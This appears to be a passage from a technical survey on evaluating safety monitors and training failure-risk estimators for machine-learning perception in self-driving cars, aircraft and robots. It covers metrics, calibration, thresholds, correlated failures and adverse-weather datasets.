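An overlapping team, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for such a report. In their simplest form, each is a share of the n inputs in a test:

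- safety gain: SG = #{wrong outputs that the monitor rejects} / n
- residual hazard: RH = #{wrong outputs that the monitor accepts} / n
- availability cost: AC = #{correct outputs that the monitor rejects} / n

SG and RH add up to the component's error rate without a monitor. The share of errors caught is SG / (SG + RH), and the share of alarms that are correct is SG / (SG + AC).

The simple form treats all errors as equally bad. But reading a 30 sign as a 20 does much less harm than reading a stop sign as a 30. The general form therefore compares what happens afterwards. Let R_S be the total safety score over the rest of the drive, and R_M the total progress towards the destination. With f for the network, m for the monitor and f* for a perfect network, the measures are averages over all the inputs in the operational design domain:

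SG = E[R_S(f, m) − R_S(f)]

RH = E[R_S(f*) − R_S(f, m)]

AC = E[R_M(f) − R_M(f, m)]

In one experiment by Guerin and colleagues, the two forms led to very different assessments of the same monitor. A simulated car used a neural network to detect pedestrians, and a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared and vanished implausibly. They ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

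| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors on individual images and rejected few correct outputs, but it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. One reason for the lost time is that a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. If false alarms affect 6.5% of images and occur at random, the first one comes after about 15 of a run's 220 images on average.

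False alarms can also reduce safety, which the simple form cannot show. The team tested a monitor for a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. The monitor rejects landing places that look dangerous on closer inspection, and if it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when measured over individual landing places, but about a third when measured at the place where the drone would finally land, because rejecting a good place sometimes left only worse ones.

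### A high ranking with a useless alarm

Papers on OOD detection usually report the AUROC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. But a working monitor needs a specific threshold, and the AUROC includes many with false-alarm rates that no operator would tolerate.

Suppose hypothetical monitor A scores 60% of failures higher than any ordinary input and the other 40% just like ordinary inputs. Its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. Monitor B's scores for failures are spread evenly across the top 30% of ordinary scores, which gives it a higher AUROC of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. But if the operator can accept false alarms on only 1% of ordinary inputs, A catches about 60% of failures and B catches about 3%.

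Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers write the requirement as a false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate. That would show the problem with monitor B, but it still leaves out how often the component fails, which strongly affects how likely it is that the component is failing when an alarm sounds.

Suppose the component fails in one situation out of 1,000, and the monitor detects 99% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 situations there are 100 failures, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other 99,900 situations, which is 999 times. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are correct, or about 9%.

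| | Component failing | Component working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

On a test set in which half the situations were failures, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half its alarms to be correct in operation.

A monitor like this one can still be very useful. An alarm raises the probability of failure from 0.1% to 9%, and the absence of one lowers it to about one in 99,000. Whether ten false alarms for each real one are acceptable depends on the fallback. Slowing down eleven times to avoid one crash is probably worthwhile, but eleven emergency stops on a motorway may cause a crash.

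### What 92 trials without a miss can prove

The detection rate of 99% is itself hard to establish. In the simulated braking test, the detectors of Cai and Koutsoukos missed none of the 92 approaches in heavy rain. If a monitor's true miss rate is r and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − r)^92. Setting this equal to 5% gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/92) ≈ 0.032.

Zero misses in 92 trials is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to 3.2% at 95% confidence. With no misses, this upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials. Demonstrating a miss rate below 1% takes 299 trials without a miss, and below 0.1% it takes almost 3,000. If one miss occurs, the number of trials needed for 1% rises from 299 to 473.

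The bound also applies only to approaches like the simulated ones, and it limits failures to detect rain, not failures to detect errors by the distance network. In the painted-road test, the car crashed in 66% of the episodes that triggered an alarm. The attacks in that test were designed to cause traffic violations, so oddities that occur naturally on a road would probably lead to a crash far less often.

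### Three monitors for a runway detector

In an experiment published in April 2026, Dario and colleagues applied the three measures to a plausible aviation task, in which a small object-detection network, YOLOv5-n, has to find the runway in an image taken during landing. After removing the training images outside their ODD, the researchers had 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five others for validation. They kept all images of a given runway in the same set because they are so similar.

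The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways. Dario and colleagues counted an image as an error if a predicted box and the true one shared less than 70% of their combined area, or if the network missed even one runway or detected one that wasn't there. By this standard, the network erred on 20.2% of the images.

They added three monitors in sequence:

- The *ODD monitor* checks the aircraft's position and attitude against a permitted landing cone. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll by no more than 10 degrees.
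- The *OOD monitor* checks the brightness, saturation, entropy and edge detail of the image against the training data.
- The *internal-state monitor* is the box monitor, also described earlier.

The table gives the results as percentages of all 2,212 images. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of rejected images that the network got wrong.

| Monitors | Errors rejected (SG) | Errors accepted (RH) | Correct outputs rejected (AC) | Rejections that were right |
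|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| Internal state | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 21 |
| ODD + internal state | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27 |
| OOD + internal state | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 26 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

Together, the monitors cut accepted errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of images but wrongly rejected 31.1%. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

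The result looks even weaker when compared with rejecting images at random. The three monitors rejected 40.8% of the images and caught errors on 9.7% of all images, while random rejection at the same rate would have caught errors on 8.2%. Most of the halving of errors therefore came from using the network on fewer images, and the network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that the monitors accepted.

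On these ordinary images, only the internal-state monitor's alarms carried much information about errors. An alarm from the OOD monitor raised the probability of an error only from 20% to 21%. The monitors' combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains, and Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors therefore complement one another. Three monitors that caught errors independently would still have done slightly better, with a gain of 10.2%.

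### The same monitors in fog and noise

The OOD monitor is meant to detect unusual images, so Dario and colleagues also corrupted the test images in five ways, at three levels of severity. These are the results at the highest severity, again as percentages of all images.

| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | Errors accepted, OOD monitor | Correct outputs rejected, OOD monitor | Errors accepted, internal-state monitor | Correct outputs rejected, internal-state monitor |
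|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 60.5 | 0.0 | 39.5 | 40.1 | 9.8 |
| Defocus blur | 61.6 | 0.0 | 38.4 | 48.6 | 15.4 |
| Fog | 29.3 | 1.2 | 66.6 | 21.3 | 9.0 |
| Frosted blur | 40.7 | 12.4 | 43.3 | 32.4 | 10.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 81.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 76.9 | 8.5 |

In the heaviest fog, the OOD monitor caught 96% of the network's errors, but it rejected about 95% of all the images to do so. The network still located the runway correctly in 71% of them. The monitor detected fog very well but could barely distinguish the foggy images the network would get wrong from those it would get right.

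Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruptions are rare. Fog is not rare at some airports, but a better defence is that their written ODD allows only clear daylight without fog or rain. The ODD monitor could not check this because the data set does not include weather, so the OOD monitor was in effect enforcing the weather limit. On that reading, most of the 66.6% were proper refusals to operate outside the permitted conditions. They count as mistakes in the availability cost only because that metric is based on whether each output was correct.

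With heavy noise, the internal-state monitor did worse than chance. The network was wrong on 36% of the images the monitor rejected and 89% of those it accepted. This fits the earlier suggestion that the monitor has nothing to check when the network detects no runway.

### Failing on the same inputs

A network and its monitor can fail together, for example when noise disables both. They may use the same camera, so dirt on the lens affects both. They may also learn from the same images, so both may treat a condition that those images cover poorly as normal. A monitor built into the network also depends on the network's own features, and Hodge and colleagues warn that this ties its performance tightly to the component's. A separate monitor avoids that dependence, but some inputs are hard for both.

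Multiplying the component's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate gives the rate of undetected failures only if the miss rate was measured on this component's actual failures, rather than on some other set of dangerous inputs, and in the mix of conditions where the component will operate. Under those conditions, if the component fails in one situation out of 1,000 and the monitor misses 1% of failures, an undetected failure should occur once in 100,000 situations.

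To see how large the error can be, suppose 1% of situations involve heavy rain. The component fails in 5% of rainy situations and 0.05% of dry ones. The monitor would miss 50% of failures in rain and 0.5% in dry weather. Averaged over all situations, the component fails 0.1% of the time and the monitor's chance of missing a failure is 1%, just as before. But the rate of undetected failures is

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0005 × 0.005 ≈ 0.00025,

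which is one in 4,000 situations, 25 times the rate from multiplying the averages. Almost all of it comes from the rain. In general, if c(x) is the component's probability of failing in situation x and m(x) is the monitor's probability of missing that failure, then

E[c(x) m(x)] = E[c(x)] · E[m(x)] + Cov(c(x), m(x)).

The covariance is positive when situations that are hard for the component also tend to be hard for the monitor. It would be negative if the monitor performed best in the situations where the component performed worst, as designers hope.

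### A safer driver in a less safe car

Even a miss rate measured on real failures can become outdated when the component changes. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) demonstrated this in the CARLA simulator. A neural network drove the car from camera images, while a separate monitor, which shared no sensor or training data with the network, used lidar and conventional software to trigger emergency braking.

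The researchers saved five versions of the network during training and tested each in 2,400 scenarios that varied in route and in the number of vehicles and pedestrians. They let the network drive until it crashed or arrived. Then they replayed each drive and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before any crash. The table compares the second version with the fifth, the most fully trained.

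| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when each drove alone, but 18% more often when each drove with the same monitor active. Training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor could have prevented anyway, and more of the remaining crashes were of kinds it could not handle.

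Averaged over all traffic levels, the car crashed 0.174 times per kilometre with the fifth version and the monitor. Multiplying the fifth version's crash rate without the monitor by the monitor's old miss rate gives 0.107, which is 39% too low.

These cars drove very badly, and Terrosi and colleagues present the numbers only to show that the effect can occur. They trained the network only once, so the experiment does not show how common the effect is. The set-up also favoured the monitor, which could prevent crashes but never cause one. Even so, developers have to test the network and the monitor together after every update to the network, which takes a lot of work.

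Safety standards address part of this problem. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes what IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems, requires when a monitor checks a learned component. The two must be sufficiently independent, and engineers must look for failures that share a cause or spread from one to the other, then remove the causes. They may then treat the learned component as irrelevant to safety and assign its original safety level to the monitor.

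The independence requirement is hard to meet for an autoencoder trained on the same images as the network it monitors. Terrosi's lidar monitor would come much closer, but the share of crashes it prevented still depended on which version of the network was driving.

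## Training a risk estimator on labelled failures and adverse conditions

In heavy fog, Dario and colleagues' OOD monitor rejected many images in which the network had still found the runway. A risk estimator might do better, because its developers train it on both foggy images that the network handled correctly and foggy images that it got wrong. This training requires labelled failures, which are much scarcer than ordinary recordings.

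*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018), an early example, compared a driving network's speed and steering with a human driver's, counted large differences as failures, and trained a second model to predict them so that a person could take over. It found failures easier to predict than correct driving decisions. But a car can brake earlier than that driver did without making a mistake, and each definition of a "large" difference needed its own predictor.

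Developers build newer estimators in much the same way. They record difficult conditions, run the learned component on the recordings and label each moment. They then train a second model to predict the labels, calibrate its probabilities and choose a threshold.

### Finding enough bad weather

Thick fog accounts for about 0.01% of typical driving in North America, according to *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019). Recording ten hours of it would therefore take about 100,000 hours of ordinary driving. To find more bad weather, Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 km through northern Europe in February and December. They labelled one frame in every 100, which gave them roughly 5,500 clear frames, 4,000 with snow or rain, 1,000 with light fog and 1,000 with dense fog. They still considered harsh weather too rare in their data for training and used it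 only for testing.

The annotators judged the weather by eye. They labelled fog as light when visibility fell below 1 km and as dense below 100 metres, and they put fog with rain or snow in the rain or snow category. A further 1,500 labelled frames come from a fog chamber with visibility of 30, 40 or 50 metres.

An estimator's developers also need to know what was in the scene, which is hard to establish from an image that people cannot make out either. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove every route again in clear weather. Annotators first marked only what they could identify with certainty in the bad image, then used the clear image and the surrounding video to correct and complete their labels. Annotation took an average of 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,000 hours for the whole set. For *MUSES*, Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024) also let annotators consult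 other sensors, including lidar, and the average rose to 4.6 hours.

Other datasets concentrate on one condition or one sensor. The *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (CADC, 2020) covers snow. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) presents WADS-3D, another snow dataset, built from lidar recordings in northern Michigan. The *LYNRED Mobility Dataset* (Arbez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) pairs visible and infrared images from around Grenoble.

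| Dataset | Labelled data | Conditions | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog | 13,500 frames | Clear, light fog, dense fog, snow or rain | Boxes around objects, weather category |
| CADC | 7,000 frames | Snow | 3D boxes around objects |
| ACDC | 4,006 images | Fog, night, rain, snow (about 1,000 each) | A class for every pixel, plus a mask of unclear regions |
| MUSES | 2,500 images | Clear, fog, rain and snow, each by day and by night | A class and object for every pixel, plus a difficulty map |
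| WADS-3D | 4,100 frames, 30,104 cars | Snow, up to very heavy | 3D boxes around cars |
| LYNRED-MDS | 4,000 image pairs | Varied weather and light | Boxes around objects |

These datasets are small for machine learning, and they under-represent mixed conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues deliberately recorded only one adverse condition at a time and kept only the most intense stretches, so ACDC contains no rain at night and little drizzle. MUSES includes bad weather at night, but has only 250 images of each combination.

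Sensor faults are easier to produce on demand. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds controlled blockages and faults to existing camera, radar and lidar recordings. Simulation can also supply weather at different levels of severity. *FogDrive* (2026) has 132,996 simulated frames showing the same scenes in clear air and at three densities of fog, though a developer who uses them has to trust that the simulated fog is realistic.

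Errors in the labels pass directly into the estimator. *DinoRADE* (2026) estimates that weather completely blocked the camera in 4,900 of the 35,000 frames in K-Radar, a radar dataset. It also reports real objects without labels. If a detector correctly finds such an object, comparison with the labels counts the detection as an error, and the estimator learns to predict the annotators' omissions.

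### What a label can record

Developers next run the learned component on these recordings, preferably ones they did not use to train it. A network usually makes fewer errors on its training images, so an estimator that learns from those images will probably underestimate the risk on new ones. The developers then have to decide what counts as a failure.

| Label | Cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
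| Weather or sensor fault | Low: one tag can cover many frames | Whether the component copes with the condition |
| Error against ground truth | High: up to several hours per image | Whether the error endangers anyone |
| Human takeover | Low once a test fleet is on the road | Failures the driver didn't notice |
| Collision in simulation | A simulator and computing time | Whatever the simulator doesn't reproduce |

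A model trained on weather labels learns to detect weather, but developers must still determine in which weather the component fails. Error labels record those failures directly, but they give the same weight to a missed pedestrian on a distant pavement as to one in front of the car.

Takeovers can serve as labels for dangerous situations because they reflect a trained person's judgement, but that person was often merely being careful. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) found that test drivers had initiated more than 80% of the disengagements in its data, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or because they didn't trust the car. Drivers also overlook failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that drivers most likely become worse at stepping in as the learned functions improve, so a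 falling takeover rate could partly reflect reduced attention.

Takeovers contain some information about danger. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examined 1,887 episodes in which a car with driver assistance was closing on the vehicle ahead, and the assistance disengaged in 308 of them. Drivers were more likely to take over when "excess looming", a measure based on how quickly the vehicle ahead grows in the driver's view, was greater. *DRARL* (2025) uses an OOD test to separate casual takeovers from real failures of the driving policy. In a pedestrian-crossing scenario, it correctly marked 2,221 of 2,400 frames as casual. Such a test would remove many unnecessary takeovers from the labels but could not restore the failures that drivers missed.

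Simulated collisions avoid both problems, because the simulator records every one. Developers can also count near misses as failures, as *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) does when the time to collision is below 0.1 seconds. But the labels reflect the simulator's simplifications. Cai and Koutsoukos's simulated rain, for example, could never produce a label for a skid.

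Any of these labels must cover future failures for the estimator to give a useful warning. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, recommend a *prediction horizon* roughly as long as the fallback needs. For the braking car, developers might label a moment as a failure if the distance error exceeds one metre at any time in the next two seconds. Two identical stretches of input can then get opposite labels because they are followed by different outcomes. Developers can label both as dangerous, which is cautious but leads to more alarms, or let the estimator learn the average of the labels.

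### A loss for rare failures

Let yᵢ be 1 if moment i is a failure and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ be the estimator's output. A common choice of loss is the *weighted cross-entropy*:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ [w yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)].

With w = 1, this is the ordinary cross-entropy. If 1% of the moments are failures, an estimator that always outputs 0.01 has a loss of 0.056, compared with 0.69 for one that always outputs 0.5. Training may stall at this useless solution. Setting w to 99 gives the failures the same total weight as the successes.

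The weight distorts the probabilities, however. At an input where the component really fails with probability π, the loss is lowest when

p / (1 − p) = w · π / (1 − π).

The quantity p/(1 − p) is the *odds*. With w = 99, a true probability of 1% becomes an output of 50%. Developers can undo this by dividing the output odds by w. Repeating each failure 99 times in the training data has the same effect and needs the same correction.

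### Calibrating the output

An estimator is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all the moments for which it outputs 0.2, the component should fail in about 20%. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Developers sort the outputs on held-back data into groups of similar size of output, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. They then compare each group's average output p̄_b with its actual share of failures f_b:

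ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |f_b − p̄_b|.

Suppose 9,000 moments have an average output of 0.02 and a failure rate of 1%, while another 1,000 have an average output of 0.6 and a failure rate of 30%. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.039.

Platt scaling, a standard correction, fits two numbers a and b on held-back data and replaces the log-odds of each output p with a · log(p/(1 − p)) + b. In this example it would lower the outputs in both groups. When a is positive, it does not change the order of the outputs, so it cannot correct an estimator that ranks dangerous moments below safe ones.

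When failures are rare, a low ECE is weak evidence that an estimator is useful. An estimator that always outputs the average failure rate has an ECE of zero but gives no warning. If 100 moments in 100,000 have high outputs, averaging 0.8 when the true failure rate is 0.2, they add just 0.0006 to the ECE. These moments trigger alarms, so developers should check their calibration separately. The *Brier score*, the average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)², penalises poor ranking, but ordinary moments dominate that average too.

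### When the training data contain too many failures

Held-back data can only calibrate an estimator for the failure rate in those data. Developers usually collect far more failures than normal operation would produce, because otherwise they would have almost none to learn from. If the training data contain a share π of failures and real operation a share π′, the corrected probability p′ satisfies

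p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) · [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

Suppose the estimator outputs 0.8, the training data contain 30% failures, and the component fails in 0.1% of real operation. The output odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds of failure are 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.429 in the training data and 0.001/0.999 ≈ 0.001 in operation. The corrected odds are therefore 4 × 0.001/0.429 ≈ 0.0093, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

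So an output that suggested near-certain failure corresponds to a corrected risk of one in 108, or 0.9%, which is still nine times the average risk. Small calibration errors near 1 now matter a great deal, because an original output of 0.99 corresponds to a corrected risk of only 19%, while an output of 0.998 corresponds to 50%.

The correction assumes that the training data and operation differ only in how common failures are. Failures in the training data must look like failures in operation, and the same goes for successes. This assumption would be wrong if developers collected nearly all their failures in dense fog, while failures on the road came mainly from glare. The correction also requires an estimate of the real failure rate, which may be hard to get before the system has operated for long.

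### Choosing a threshold from the costs

With corrected probabilities, the threshold follows from two costs. Let C_M be the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of a false alarm. If the fallback fully prevents the harm, an alarm is worthwhile when p′ · C_M exceeds (1 − p′) · C_F, or

p′ > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.5%, and the 0.9% risk from the example justifies an alarm. At only 50 times as bad, the threshold is 2% and the system should carry on. The threshold also depends on how much harm the fallback prevents. If it prevents only half, the 200 effectively becomes 100, the threshold rises to 1%, and the 0.9% risk no longer quite justifies an alarm.

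Most researchers fix a false-alarm rate, such as 5%, rather than take the uncomfortable step of assigning a numerical penalty to a crash. That rate still implies some ratio between the penalties for a crash and a false alarm, but researchers don't have to state it.

### Predicting missed people

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained an estimator to judge the whole image, because a missed pedestrian leaves no detection to score. Each image is labelled 1 if the detector misses anyone and 0 if it finds everyone. A person counts as found if the overlap between a predicted box and the true box is at least half of their combined area.

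The experiments used YOLOv8 as the detector and 64,115 photographs from the COCO dataset. The estimator compares features from inside YOLOv8 with an embedding of the same image from the vision foundation model DINO. Training with cross-entropy pulls the two representations together when YOLOv8 detects everyone in the image and pushes them apart when it misses someone. The angle between them serves as the warning score.

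YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 new photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues set the risk estimator's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, and YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images that the estimator accepted. The estimator's AUROC was 0.93, while three OOD scores computed from YOLOv8's features reached only 0.53 to 0.54. This strongly supports Guérin and colleagues' point that unfamiliarity is a poor guide to errors on ordinary images.

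Much of the advantage seems to come from the labels and the combination of both sets of features. A group of small networks trained with the same labels but using only DINO embeddings raised the share of people found to just 69.1%. When Zimmermann and colleagues kept both sets of features but replaced the angle with an ordinary output layer, the share was 83.7%, almost as high as with the full method.

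The 84.5% figure excludes people in the rejected images. The detector is more likely to miss someone in a photograph of a crowd, so part of the estimator's success may come from rejecting crowds, and a car that can't operate near crowds is not very useful. YOLOv8 was also trained on the same photographs used for the estimator's training labels and threshold. The test photographs were new to both, but the labels probably overstated the detector's performance.

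The method transferred only partly to unfamiliar images. On photographs of rain, fog and snow, recall (the share of people found) rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over six unfamiliar domains, including sketches, cartoons and tattoos, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion reports 85% recall on both ordinary and novel images, which contradicts its results for the novel ones. Its measures also do not test calibration. The chosen threshold corresponds to an output of about 0.08, but it is unknown whether the detector misses someone in 8% of images with that output.

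### Readable rules for a driving camera

An estimator that compares embeddings is very hard for engineers to inspect. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor designed to be readable. The monitor groups driving images into "dataclouds" of similar conditions and attaches a rule to each. The rules are called fuzzy because an image can belong to a group to a greater or lesser degree.

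Salvi and colleagues used 6,127 images from BDD100K, a driving dataset with tags for weather, type of road and time of day, and added measurements such as brightness and contrast. Each image's label recorded whether an object detector had missed something. Training produced ten rules, two of which predicted unreliable detection. One described dark, low-contrast city streets on clear nights, and the other overcast city streets in daytime. They turned these two rules into exclusions in a written operational design domain. A safety engineer can read and dispute such rules, which is an advantage over a neural network.

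It did much worse as a monitor. The table shows results, as percentages of images, for the 87% of 2,626 further images that lay inside the new domain. The random monitor raised alarms by chance.

| What counts as an error | Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any missed object | Random | 20.2 | 19.4 | 23.6 |
| Any missed object | Neural network | 3.3 | 44.2 | 5.0 |
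| Any missed object | Fuzzy rules | 1.8 | 39.7 | 1.4 |
| Hazardous miss | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 43.1 |
| Hazardous miss | Neural network | 0.48 | 0.09 | 76.9 |
| Hazardous miss | Fuzzy rules | 0.00 | 0.50 | 3.2 |

Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that their monitor increases safety more than other monitors do. But it produced no safety gain for hazardous misses, meaning missed cars in the zone directly ahead. They attribute this to the restricted domain, which left little for a monitor to improve. Yet the detector missed at least one object in roughly 40% of the images inside that domain.

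The test is also too small to settle the matter. The percentages imply only about 9 to 13 hazardous misses, and a monitor that raised alarms on a random 3.2% of images would have about a 70% chance of catching none of 11 such misses. The first two columns of results should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but for missed objects the sums range from 39.6% to 47.5%, so small differences between monitors mean little.

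People supplied the weather and road tags, but a car in service would need its own source for them, and errors in that source would cause errors in the monitor.

### Learning the limits of a taxiing network

Torfah and colleagues monitored TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline. They gave the monitor inputs that the aircraft could measure independently, and deliberately withheld the camera images and the network's output. In effect, they learned an operational design domain from failures instead of writing one in advance.

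Torfah and colleagues ran 500 simulations with varied weather, times of day and starting positions. The aircraft had ten seconds to come within 2.5 metres of the centreline and then had to stay there. To leave time for a handover, they labelled each moment by whether the aircraft met this requirement in at least eight of the ten time steps starting five steps later, so brief lapses were ignored. The monitor was a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions about the conditions. They weighted its errors to reduce misses, accepting more false alarms in return.

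The first tree raised alarms mainly between noon and six in clear weather, and raised far fewer under heavy cloud. This matched an earlier finding that the aircraft's own shadow confused TaxiNet. But the aircraft still strayed near the 1,000-foot markers, where black skid marks covered the centreline. The monitor could not detect this problem from the weather and time of day. After Torfah and colleagues gave it information about skid marks over the last ten time steps, it switched to a safe controller on the marked stretch and back afterwards.

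The study illustrates these results with individual runs and gives no miss or false-alarm rates, so it is better evidence for the method of diagnosis than for the monitor. In Torfah's talk *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy*, a later step is to search for cases the monitor gets wrong and use them to refine it.

### Robots that fail half the time

Robot arms are convenient for studying failure because they fail often and usually harmlessly. *SAFE* describes a detector trained on the internal features of a vision-language-action model during successful and failed runs. The researchers hoped that failures in different tasks would produce similar features, so that the detector would also work on tasks it wasn't trained on.

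A person labels only the outcome of each run, so every moment of a failed run counts as a failure, including the first seconds, when the robot may still be doing well. This saves a great deal of labelling but makes it less clear when the failure began. One version of the detector uses cross-entropy and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The other adds up a score at every step, so its output can exceed 1 and is not a probability.

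In simulation, the detector reached an average AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78 on new tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best feature distance. On familiar tasks the two were nearly equal, at 0.81 to 0.82 for the detector and 0.81 for the distance. The distance scores also used failed runs, so this comparison tests the learned model rather than the value of failure labels. The detector added less than a millisecond of computation.

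For the real robot, the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures in each of 13 tasks, so failures make up half the data whatever the robot's true success rate. Rajaprakash and colleagues later extended the method. Before they added altered scenes and instructions, one of their simulated training sets contained 16 failures in 452 runs and one of their real sets contained 27 in 44. The same output from estimators trained on these two sets would mean quite different risks, so comparing them requires the correction for failure frequency.

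Other successors change the inputs or the labels. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the size of the robot's planned movements and how consistent each plan is with the last. *FailureSpot* (2026) addresses the timing problem by detecting failures at particular moments, using few labels. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) predicts failures and sorts them into types.

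### Snow that seems to help

A risk estimator can learn a misleading association even when its training labels are correct. Yang and Bos ran five lidar-based car detectors on WADS-3D and sorted the frames by the amount of falling snow. All five became *more* accurate as the snow grew heavier, and the same happened on the Canadian data. An estimator trained on these recordings could easily learn to predict lower risk in heavy snow.

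When Yang and Bos removed the snowflakes from the Michigan data, average precision rose by 6.7%, but the detectors still did better in frames that had contained more snow. This seems to be because of snow on the cars, which makes them slightly larger and scatters light back to the sensor more evenly than shiny paint does. More laser points came back from each car in heavier snow (correlation 0.82). Cars might be even easier to detect in clear air after a snowfall. It is not known whether snow also makes pedestrians easier to detect.

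Weather in driving datasets also correlates with location. CADC's snow comes from about 20 km of driving over three days in one region of Ontario. If developers combined it with clear images from Germany, a model could tell the two apart by the road signs without learning anything about snow. Recording the same routes in different conditions, as in ACDC and MUSES, makes this shortcut harder to learn. *Boreas Road Trip* (Lisus, Papais and colleagues, 2026) describes 60 recordings made by repeating nine routes, although the weather varied on only some of them. The dataset in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) covers each of four route types in six conditions, including direct sunlight. Repeating routes would not have prevented the problem with the snow-covered cars, because the snow changed the cars themselves.

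### Labels that expire

The shadow problem in TaxiNet disappeared after engineers retrained the network on images from clear afternoons. A monitor trained on the old failures would keep raising false alarms on clear afternoons, and it would not have been trained to detect any new weakness that retraining had introduced.

When developers retrain a component, the work needed to update its failure labels depends on the type of label. The pixel labels in ACDC describe the street, so they stay valid, and developers only have to run the new network on the old images and compare its output with the labels again. They can also rerun simulations, though this takes computing time. Takeovers are the hardest to replace, because the new component would have driven differently and the driver might never have intervened. Labels that were easy to collect can therefore take a lot of work to keep current over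 a few updates.

A component good enough for public roads may produce almost no real failures in a test fleet. Each update also tends to remove known failures, leaving fewer examples for the next estimator. Simulation or deliberately damaged images can supply more examples, but these reflect the failures that developers thought of.

### Guarding the estimator

Some adverse conditions are missing from the labels. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) found that many popular driving datasets record night and rain, but fewer document fog, snow, glare or wet roads. The crashes that NHTSA reviewed involved glare and airborne dust, and neither has a category in ACDC or MUSES. An estimator trained on such data still outputs a risk score in airborne dust, but the score may well be low because the model was never trained to treat dust as dangerous.

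Zimmermann and colleagues tried to make their score raise an alarm on unfamiliar images. Unrelated high-dimensional vectors are usually almost at right angles, so such an image should produce a large angle. The results suggest that this is not enough, because the estimator's AUROC fell from 0.93 on ordinary photographs to 0.80 on the unfamiliar domains. The nearest-neighbour OOD score's AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.69 on the same domains, and the sketches and handmade objects it selected contained fewer missed people than those the estimator selected.

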